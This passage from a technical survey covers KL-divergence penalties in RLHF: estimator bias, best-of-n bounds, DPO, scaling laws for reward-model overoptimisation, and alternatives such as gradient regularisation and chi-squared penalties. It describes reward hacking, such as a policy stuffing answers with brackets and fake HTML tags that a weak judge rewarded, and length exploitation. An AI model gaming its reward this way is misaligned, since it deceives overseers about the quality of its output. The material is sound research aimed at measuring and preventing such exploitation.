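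In the earlier example, the reference gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5. The first estimator, k1, is −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B, while k3 is 0.21 for A and 0.81 for B. Both average 0.51 nats, the true divergence, but k3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. k2 averages 0.73, so it is biased, though the bias is small when the two policies are close.

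An accurate estimate of the divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The policy affects the divergence by determining both which responses are sampled and the log ratio of each one. A programmer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in the PPO step above, or put it directly into the loss, the function that the software differentiates to update the model. In the second case, the software treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the policy's effect on which responses are sampled.

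The average gradient of k1 is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = 0, because the probabilities always add up to one, so at any β the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The average gradient of k3 is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. GRPO, a popular relative of PPO that has no value model and compares several responses to the same prompt, uses k3. k2 happens to give the correct gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

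The swapped divergence is a poor form of pessimism because it only lightly penalises adding a response that the reference almost never gives. Suppose the reference gives B with a probability of one in a million and otherwise gives A, the reward model scores B one point higher, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives B about 2% of the time under the intended penalty, but 90% of the time under the swapped one. That 90% would hardly change if B were even rarer under the reference. The danger is smaller in practice, because a real training run would have to sample B before it could reinforce it.

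Tang and Munos found that the error sometimes makes no visible difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a light penalty (β = 0.001), and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL divergence as the correct gradient. They suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. The substitution seems to matter most after the policy has moved far from the reference, when protection against reward errors is most needed.

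Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. The gradients in the table are for a single choice between responses.

| Estimator | Where it goes | Average gradient is that of | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | stable |
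| k1 | loss | nothing (zero) | often unstable |
| k3 | reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) | partial or total collapse |
| k3 | loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | stable |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse in the third row to high bias and variance. A more specific cause may be the minus sign, which makes the "penalty" reward the policy for increasing the swapped divergence. That divergence grows without limit as the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives.

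Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. With the Qwen model at β = 0.05, its accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training subject. With the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. An automatic checker supplied the rewards, so these experiments provide little evidence about protection against a faulty reward model. Smaller values of β gave better results, as expected when there are no reward errors to guard against. When responses came from versions of the policy that were several updates old, both stable versions of the penalty prevented instability that appeared without a KL term.

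Tang and Munos point out a second mistake, which affects long responses. A loss that sums per-token penalties ignores how an early token changes which later tokens come up, so it gives at best part of the right gradient. Subtracting the penalty from the reward avoids this, because each token's advantage then includes the penalties that follow it.

### Best-of-n sampling as an implicit limit

Best-of-n sampling can return a response only if that response is among the n draws. The chance that a given response y is drawn at least once is at most n × π_ref(y), so no response can become more than n times as likely as under the reference, whatever the reward model's scores are. The coverage coefficient therefore cannot exceed n, and the KL divergence cannot exceed log n.

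A more exact figure requires one more step. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference's output that scores no higher. If there are no ties and every single response is rare, the ranks of the reference's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The average of log u for the best draw is −1/n, which gives

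KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Largest possible probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 |

For large n, each extra nat of KL divergence requires nearly three times as many samples. Ziegler's target of 6 nats corresponds to the best of about 1,100 responses, and the target of 10 nats to the best of about 60,000. Few applications could generate that many responses for every prompt, so the compute required tends by itself to keep best-of-n near the reference. PPO moves the policy away from the reference during training, so it doesn't need extra samples for each prompt.

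Even at equal KL divergence, best-of-n is more conservative about very rare responses. In the earlier example, the reference gives a bad answer once in a million times and the reward model scores it at 10. If the other answers all score very close to 1, without exact ties, the best of 60,000 samples is the bad answer about 6% of the time. A policy that maximises the average score within a budget of 10 nats gives it 76% of the time. The KL budget allows a huge increase in one response's probability if the average stays within the limit, whereas best-of-n caps the increase for each response separately. Best-of-n also uses only the ranking of the scores, so an answer overrated by a thousand points gains no more probability than one overrated just enough to come first.

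The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. At most, best-of-n can always return the better output, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

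The formula is close to the true divergence when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats when δ is one in a million and n is 16. Long, open-ended answers usually meet the condition, but short factual ones may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose when n was only about 20. Published comparisons of best-of-n with reinforcement learning, including one by Gao and colleagues, use the formula, so any error it introduces overstates how far best-of-n moves.

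Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-n with the optimal policy under a KL penalty in an example with three possible answers. The two methods gave the answers quite different probabilities, but at each KL divergence their win rates against the reference, judged by the reward itself, were almost the same. Two policies can therefore look equivalent on a plot of proxy reward against KL even though they expose users to different reward errors.

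### The penalty inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which Lambert derives in the same way as above. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

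r(y) = β log [π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is the same −log P that trains a reward model, with m in place of the difference in scores:

m = β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)].

In DPO, as in PPO, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, the best-fitting policy multiplies the reference's ratio of their probabilities by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. But standard DPO never samples from the policy during training, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved on responses outside the dataset. And when each pair has only one label, as is common, the loss keeps falling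 as the policy favours the chosen response more strongly, whatever the value of β.

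## What experiments show about KL distance and true quality

If KL divergence measures how much to distrust the reward model, gains in true reward should fall behind gains in proxy reward as the policy moves away from the reference. Nearly every experiment has found this. Training with a KL penalty should also produce a better policy than training without one and stopping at the same KL divergence, but the evidence for this is mixed.

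### True reward rises, then falls

Most later work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n sampling. In all but one experiment, PPO had no KL penalty.

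The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the starting policy have a gold score of 0. The curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b log d).

Roughly, a measures the initial benefit of optimisation and b the damage that builds up with distance. Both vary with the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope grows without limit there.

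One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored well with both. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many.

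Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b*, and for PPO a single value of *a* fitted proxies of every size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. How far a policy can safely move therefore depends on the reward model's size and training data.

Gao and colleagues also used the PPO formula to estimate the value of fresh data. Suppose a team covers the same total distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), which adds up to

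d(a − b log d + b log k).

The last term should offset part of the damage. This prediction, which the team did not test, assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good as the last.

### Why the gain slows and reverses

The square root comes from the shape of the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(t × proxy reward), with t = 1/β. When t is small, expected true reward rises by about t times the covariance of true and proxy reward. The KL divergence is about ½t² times the variance of the proxy reward. Eliminating t gives

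gain in true reward ≈ √2 × ρ × σ × d,

where ρ is the correlation between true and proxy reward over the reference's responses, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward. With a correlation of 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats should raise true reward by about 0.22 standard deviations.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove this and add the next term, which is proportional to d². Their curve therefore has the same form as Gao's for best-of-n. They tested it on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, estimating the two coefficients from 30% of the items and predicting the gain on the rest. The second term made the predictions more accurate. These tests reweighted a fixed pool of texts and stopped at 0.1 nats, so they confirm the early rise with human judges but did not reach the later fall.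 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested larger distances with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They also found that the gain grows with the square root of the KL distance, up to a limit set by the amount of preference data.

Random noise in the proxy would make true reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, but ordinary noise could not make it fall. If the noise is independent of true reward and both are normally distributed, each point of proxy reward brings

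variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. That is half a point if the variances are equal, and it is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to patterns that hold in the reward model's training data and break down outside them. If longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They mention that in other experiments at OpenAI, optimised policies did write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

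This is the first premise of the pessimism argument, that errors grow where data are sparse. But the team inferred it from the shape of the curve, without measuring how the proxy's accuracy changed with KL distance.

### The penalty as early stopping

To test the penalty, Gao's team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL coefficients. At any given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score than the unpenalised run but the same gold score. A larger coefficient made the run level off sooner. The team concluded that the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping an unpenalised run early would. They left the penalty out of all their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

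The penalised policy gets more proxy reward for each nat of KL divergence because the penalty discourages changes that increase the divergence without increasing the reward. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward did not raise the gold score. This is a difficulty for the pessimism argument, because the penalised objective ranks two policies at the same KL distance by proxy score alone. It would have ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, although the gold model scored them equally.

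Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. Even their runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained, because PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL divergence from the starting policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

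### KL as a common measure of optimisation

PPO moved much further from the reference than best-of-n did for the same improvement in gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a larger KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas PPO builds each update on the one before, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of the changes PPO makes affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. Suppose training leads the policy to open every answer with a phrase that the reference uses 1% of the time, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence is then log 100 = 4.6 nats, though the answers are no better or worse. Gao and colleagues point out that, conversely, a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

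Choi and colleagues found the same inefficiency at much smaller KL distances. Their DPO-trained model, scored by a separate reward model, gained about half as much reward as ideal reweighting would have at the same KL divergence.

A limit of 10 nats therefore has different effects on different methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare them. PPO and best-of-n looked more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score peaked higher.

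KL distance is a more useful guide to true quality within a single method. In Gao's experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a less regular pattern when training rewards randomness in the policy and uses no reference model. A model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL values where models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. Training was stable with a KL penalty.

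### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and its relatives over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used three loss functions and seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the results against summaries from the dataset. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. Many runs with a small β performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse.

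Gao's PPO curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Gao's best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted them about equally well. The data therefore support the rise and fall in win rate but are not enough to distinguish Gao's two formulas.

The loss functions differed in how well they controlled the KL distance. DPO always rewards a larger margin m between the preferred and rejected responses, but IPO, a variant that minimises (m − 1)², penalises margins above 1. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β, and its largest model hardly over-optimised. SLiC, whose loss is zero for any margin above 1, did no better than DPO. Apparently it was not enough to stop rewarding larger margins, and penalising them helped.

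Rafailov and colleagues' explanation for the decline is that very different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and the reference gives A and B the same probability. The dataset has one comparison preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B probability one half each is therefore optimal, but so is one that gives them equal, tiny probabilities and puts the rest on C, which is in neither comparison. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The KL penalty from which DPO is derived would prevent this if C were rare under the reference, but DPO's loss on a finite dataset doesn't enforce that penalty.

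The policy's changes in probability followed response length more closely when the KL budget was smaller, and this effect was strongest in the smallest model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that predicts preferences. If they are right, a strong penalty limits how far the policy moves but makes it more likely to move towards a crude bias.

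Newer experiments with larger models show the same pattern. *RePO* (2025), which uses a method with no reference model, found that the win rates of models with 8 and 9 billion parameters rose and then fell as optimisation increased. It measured optimisation by the average reward margin instead of KL, and Gao's curve still fitted the results.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories, with a language model as judge. After each batch, the judge compared new pairs of stories from the current policy, and DPO trained the policy on the judge's choices with β at 0.02. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy learned from a judge of the same size that reasoned before each verdict. The policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end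 of the run. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time.

That judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 83% of a fixed set of story pairs. An untrained version of the same judge agreed on only 60%, yet the policy trained with it had a rating of 542 at the same final step. A third judge, trained to answer without reasoning, produced a policy whose rating peaked at 961. Across the sizes tested, non-reasoning judges were less accurate on the fixed set but usually better for training. All these runs used the same β, so neither β nor the judge's accuracy on existing data indicated how much over-optimisation to expect.

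### A comparison with resets and gradient regularisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared different strengths of KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the penalty with other ways of restraining the policy. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with a version of GRPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and also judged the final answers against reference answers. The team tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

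| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets with KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation steers training towards flat regions, where a small change in the policy's parameters barely changes its expected reward. The reasoning is that true quality should change gradually between similar responses, so if the reward model scores two of them very differently, at least part of the difference must be an error. A policy on a sharp peak of proxy reward is probably exploiting such an error.

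The objective subtracts γ times the squared length of the reward gradient, where γ sets the strength. To apply it, the team calculates the gradient g₁ of the training loss on a batch, shifts the parameters by a small amount εg₁, and calculates the gradient g₂ at the new position on the same responses. The update then uses

g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The added term approximates γ times the gradient of half the squared length of g₁, so following it makes the gradient smaller. The extra calculation adds little time, because generating responses takes most of each step.

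The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, but text is made of discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may favour a region that is flat but wrong. A reward model whose score rises slightly with each extra sentence could create such a region. These runs capped answers at 106 tokens, so they are a weak test of whether the method prevents excess length.

Gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty is also less certain than it looks in the table. For the 3B model, the search covered only two KL coefficients and one γ. For the 1.5B model, the team ran the whole procedure three times, with new supervised and reward models each time. The KL penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and gradient regularisation scored 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. Gradient regularisation won each time, but by much less than the scores varied between runs. In the run with the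 most accurate reward model, reference resets beat both with 42.4%. The team also put the KL penalty in the loss, using their software library's standard estimator. If that was k3, as is usual for GRPO, the penalty followed the gradient of the swapped divergence, and a correct implementation might have done better.

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref × exp(k × reward/β), which is also the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a gold reward model. After five rounds at β = 0.3, the proxy reward was close to that of a single run at β = 0.06, but the gold reward was clearly higher. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no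 fixed coefficient matched them. Of the four models in that experiment, only Qwen 1.5B did not benefit. On AlpacaFarm, resets made little difference to the two smaller models and made the 3B model worse, so the advantage may be specific to summarisation.

Where resets work, they are evidence against the idea that distance from the data is what matters. After a reset, the reference no longer represents the responses that people compared, so the penalty lets the policy drift far from them. The team also measured how well the proxy predicted the gold model's choices on the policy's outputs. In one summarisation experiment, strong gradient regularisation moved the policy to responses on which the proxy was more accurate than at the start. With the KL penalty or resets, the proxy's accuracy never rose above its starting level. Reward errors tend to grow with distance, but some directions are much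 safer than others, and KL divergence cannot distinguish them.

### What the penalty adds to early stopping

The AlpacaFarm table is a direct test of Gao's conclusion because every method in it used early stopping. If a KL penalty only stopped the policy sooner, the best point of an unpenalised run should have been as good, but it was 4 to 9 percentage points worse. One possible reason is that this version of GRPO makes a single update per batch and does not need PPO's clip, so the penalty may have provided a restraint that Gao's unpenalised runs already had. Part of the difference may also come from selection, since the team could choose the best of up to five KL coefficients for the penalised runs but could tune only the learning rate for the unpenalised ones.

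A second experiment by the same team used school mathematics problems. In some runs a rule checked the answers, and in others a small language model that had access to the correct answers judged them. The table gives accuracy on test problems at the end of training.

| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
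| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

As pessimism predicts, the penalty was useless or harmful when the reward was hard to exploit, and it prevented a collapse when the larger model trained against a weak judge. But the larger model's accuracy without the penalty had peaked early, so stopping that run in time would have avoided some of the damage. In a run with the smaller model, the unpenalised policy learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. The KL coefficient was carried over from the earlier experiments, and a better one might have done less harm with the rule-based reward.

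Developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, dropped the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability. For learned rewards, Miao, Ding and colleagues accept in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) that KL penalties reduce reward hacking considerably, but argue that they restrict the policy too much.

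The most dependable benefit of a large enough KL penalty is that the policy levels off at a limited distance from where it started, so it matters less when training stops. Without a penalty, the policy moves past its best point, and the developer needs a judge better than the reward model to decide when to stop. The developer still needs that judge to choose the penalty coefficient, because a penalty that is too weak also lets the policy pass its best point, as happened in the storytelling run with a β of 0.02.

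## Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee accurate rewards

A developer can check a reward model by asking people to compare responses from the reference policy. The trained policy gives those responses in different proportions, and its most frequent responses may be ones that the reference almost never gives. KL divergence measures uncertainty about the rewards only if large errors are extremely rare. Otherwise, a reward model that is accurate on the reference's responses can be inaccurate on the trained policy's, even when the divergence is small. The coverage coefficient gives a guarantee without this condition, and two policies with the same KL divergence can have coverage coefficients that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

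### The coverage coefficient

Fix a prompt, and let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which the policy has raised or lowered the probability of response y. The KL divergence is the policy's average of log w. The coverage coefficient, C, is the policy's average of w itself:

C = E_π[w] = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) = E_ref[w²].

C is 1 if the policy equals the reference, and larger otherwise. If a policy gives only responses from a certain set, in the same proportions as the reference, C is one divided by that set's share of the reference's output. Restricting the reference to the best half of its output gives a C of 2, and restricting it to the best 1% gives 100. Subtracting 1 from C gives E_ref[(w − 1)²], the chi-squared divergence, though some papers define the divergence as half of this.

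The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the KL divergence is at most log C. A small C therefore guarantees a small KL divergence. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small C, because a single response with a very large w can dominate the average of w while adding little to the average of log w.

### From reference data to the trained policy

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, so that ε² = E_ref[e²]. The average size of the error on the policy's responses is

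E_π[|e|] = E_ref[w |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] × E_ref[e²]) = √C × ε.

The first step rewrites an average over the policy as a weighted average over the reference. The second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The policy's estimated reward can't differ from its true reward by more than the resulting bound. If ε is 0.05, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true reward when C is 4, and within 0.5 when C is 100.

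*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) bases its case against the KL penalty on a version of this inequality. It applies the inequality to differences between rewards, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, sharpen this bound by considering the policy's gain over the reference. If σ is the standard deviation of the error over the reference's responses, the estimated gain differs from the true gain by at most σ√(C − 1). This limit is zero when the policy matches the reference, and errors shared equally by all responses don't affect it. The worst case occurs when the reward model overrates each response in proportion to w − 1, the relative increase in its probability under the policy. This would be a coincidence if the policy were chosen without looking at the scores, but training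 against the scores makes it much more likely because the policy learns to favour responses that the reward model overrates.

Bakshi and Bose study robots that plan by scoring many possible action sequences, a method closely related to best-of-n sampling. In one test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer, and the scorer learned from 300 comparisons made by one of the authors. When the author picked a winner, the choice agreed with the true ranking about 98% of the time. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none with harder search. Good labels on the original data had not produced accurate scores for the plans that the search selected. Even so, true performance within each task fell along nearly a single curve as KL divergence increased. KL can still be a usable gauge for one scorer and one method, as it was in the experiments on language models.

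### Two policies with the same KL divergence

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference data is 0.05. Policy A moves 10% of the reference's probability, taken evenly across its responses, to a single response that the reference gives one time in a million. Policy B is best-of-7 sampling.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.06 nats | at most 1.09 nats |
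| Coverage coefficient | about 10,000 | at most 7 |
| Bound on the error in estimated reward | 5.0 | 0.13 |

For policy A, the rare response contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/10⁻⁶) = 1.15 nats to the KL divergence, and the other responses contribute 0.9 × log 0.9 = −0.09. The rare response also contributes 0.1²/10⁻⁶ = 10,000 to C. For policy B, no probability ratio can exceed 7, so C, which is their average, cannot exceed 7 either.

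A bound of 5.0 is useless when the error can't exceed 1. The reference data contain practically no information about the rare response. If the reward model is wrong about it by a full point, its mean squared error rises only from 0.0025 to 0.002501.

The largest possible error in policy A's estimated reward is smaller than its bound, because the policy moved only 10% of its probability to the rare response. That response can add at most 0.1 to the error and the rest of the output 0.045, for a total of 0.145, which is not far from the bound for policy B. If the reward model's error on reference data falls by a factor of ten, the bound for policy B falls to 0.013, but policy A's estimate can still be wrong by more than 0.1. Reference data begin to constrain the error on the rare response only when the root-mean-square error drops below 0.001. Many reward models also have no fixed range, so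 their error on the rare response can be much larger. A model that overrates this response by 50 points and is right about everything else has a root-mean-square error of 0.05, yet it overestimates policy A's reward by 5.0.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a more ordinary policy is more dangerous. A policy with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from the reference can draw 27% of its output from responses that make up only 0.25% of the reference's. If the reward model overrates each of those responses by 1 and scores the rest correctly, its root-mean-square error on the reference's output is again 0.05, but it overestimates the policy's average reward by 0.27, twice the bound for best-of-7.

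A small KL divergence would be enough if the reward errors were sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. Bakshi and Bose point out that the error bound would then depend on the square root of KL. The standard form is σ√(2 KL), which gives 0.07 for policy A. But for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, an error of a full point would be twenty standard deviations out, with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰, so the bound excludes the one-in-a-million error only by assuming that it doesn't happen.

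### A limit on every algorithm

The dependence on C isn't a weakness of the proof. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no algorithm can avoid it. Take any algorithm that works from a reference policy and an imperfect reward model, and any value of C from 16 up to the largest that the reference allows. There is then a problem in which the reward model's root-mean-square error is at most ε, some policy has a coverage coefficient of at most C, and the algorithm's true reward is lower than that policy's by at least

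¼ × √C × ε.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the reward model scores every response at 0.5, which is correct for 99% of the reference policy's output. The true reward of the remaining 1% is either 1 or 0. The root-mean-square error is 0.05 in both cases, and the algorithm has the same information. If the algorithm gives those responses total probability p, its loss relative to the best policy is 0.5 × (1 − p) when their reward is 1 and 0.5 × p when it is 0. For any p, at least one of these losses is 0.25 or more. With C = 100, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.125 on the loss.

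Neither more computing power nor a better penalty helps, because the missing information is about people's preferences. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that real reward models make their errors where they do the most harm.

Best-of-n sampling generally does worse than this limit. To match a good policy with coverage coefficient C, n has to be roughly as large as C, or the draws may include nothing as good as that policy's responses. But the possible error grows as √n × ε. Huang and colleagues show that the best choice of n leaves a shortfall of about (C × ε²)^(1/3), compared with about (C × ε²)^(1/2) at the limit, and that best-of-n cannot do better in general. If C is 10 and ε is 0.05, these shortfalls are 0.29 and 0.16, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-n matches the limit, up to logarithms, if C caps all of the good policy's probability ratios, not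 just their average.

### How far each penalty lets a response rise

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R_max/β). This follows from the formula for that policy, in which the score appears in an exponent. A chi-squared penalty puts the score in a straight line. If we subtract β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the reward, the best policy is

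π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one very rare response scores R_max and all others score 0. Then λ is almost exactly −β, and the rare response's probability rises by a factor of 1 + R_max/β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a mixture of the chi-squared and KL penalties, mainly so that they can train without a separate reward model, and they prove that the mixture has a limit of the same order.

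| β (with R_max = 1) | Largest increase under KL | Largest increase under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 3 times |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 11 times |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 21 times |

In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the KL-optimal policy produced a one-in-a-million response about 2% of the time because it scored one point above the rest. The KL divergence is only 0.19 nats, but the coverage coefficient is 465, and the error bound for a reward model with an ε of 0.05 is above 1. With the chi-squared penalty, the response's probability is only eleven in a million.

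The same β means different things in the two formulas, and a larger β would make the KL penalty just as safe, but the policy would then choose good, fairly common responses less often. Limiting the largest increase in a response's probability under KL to 11 times requires a β of 0.42. Suppose a response that the reference gives 10% of the time scores 1, and everything else scores 0. The KL-optimal policy with this β gives that response 55% of the time. The chi-squared policy with β at 0.1 gives it every time, though it is equally strict about very rare responses. Because the KL policy weights responses exponentially by reward, a β that allows a tenfold increase for a small difference in reward also allows a ten-thousandfold increase for a fairly small one.

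The difference grows with more data. A team with more comparisons should be able to trust the reward model more and use a smaller β. If β equals one over the square root of the number of comparisons, it is 0.1 for 100 comparisons and 0.01 for 10,000. The largest possible increase under chi-squared then goes from 11 to 101. Under KL it goes from 22,026 to about 3 × 10⁴³, which makes any guarantee that depends on it useless. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also constructs a small bandit problem in which no value of β makes the KL penalty work well.

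### Covering one policy or all of them

Suppose there is a good policy that we would like to match, with coverage coefficient C_good. As in the bandit problem, an algorithm that simply maximises estimated reward can lose the error on the good policy plus the error on the one it trains:

shortfall ≤ ε√C_good + ε√C_trained.

Nobody knows C_trained in advance, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Theorists call this requirement *all-policy coverage*, which means that the data must represent every candidate policy. *Single-policy coverage* requires only that the data represent the good policy we want to match. Buckman and colleagues found that, in offline learning generally, ordinary methods need all-policy coverage, while pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage.

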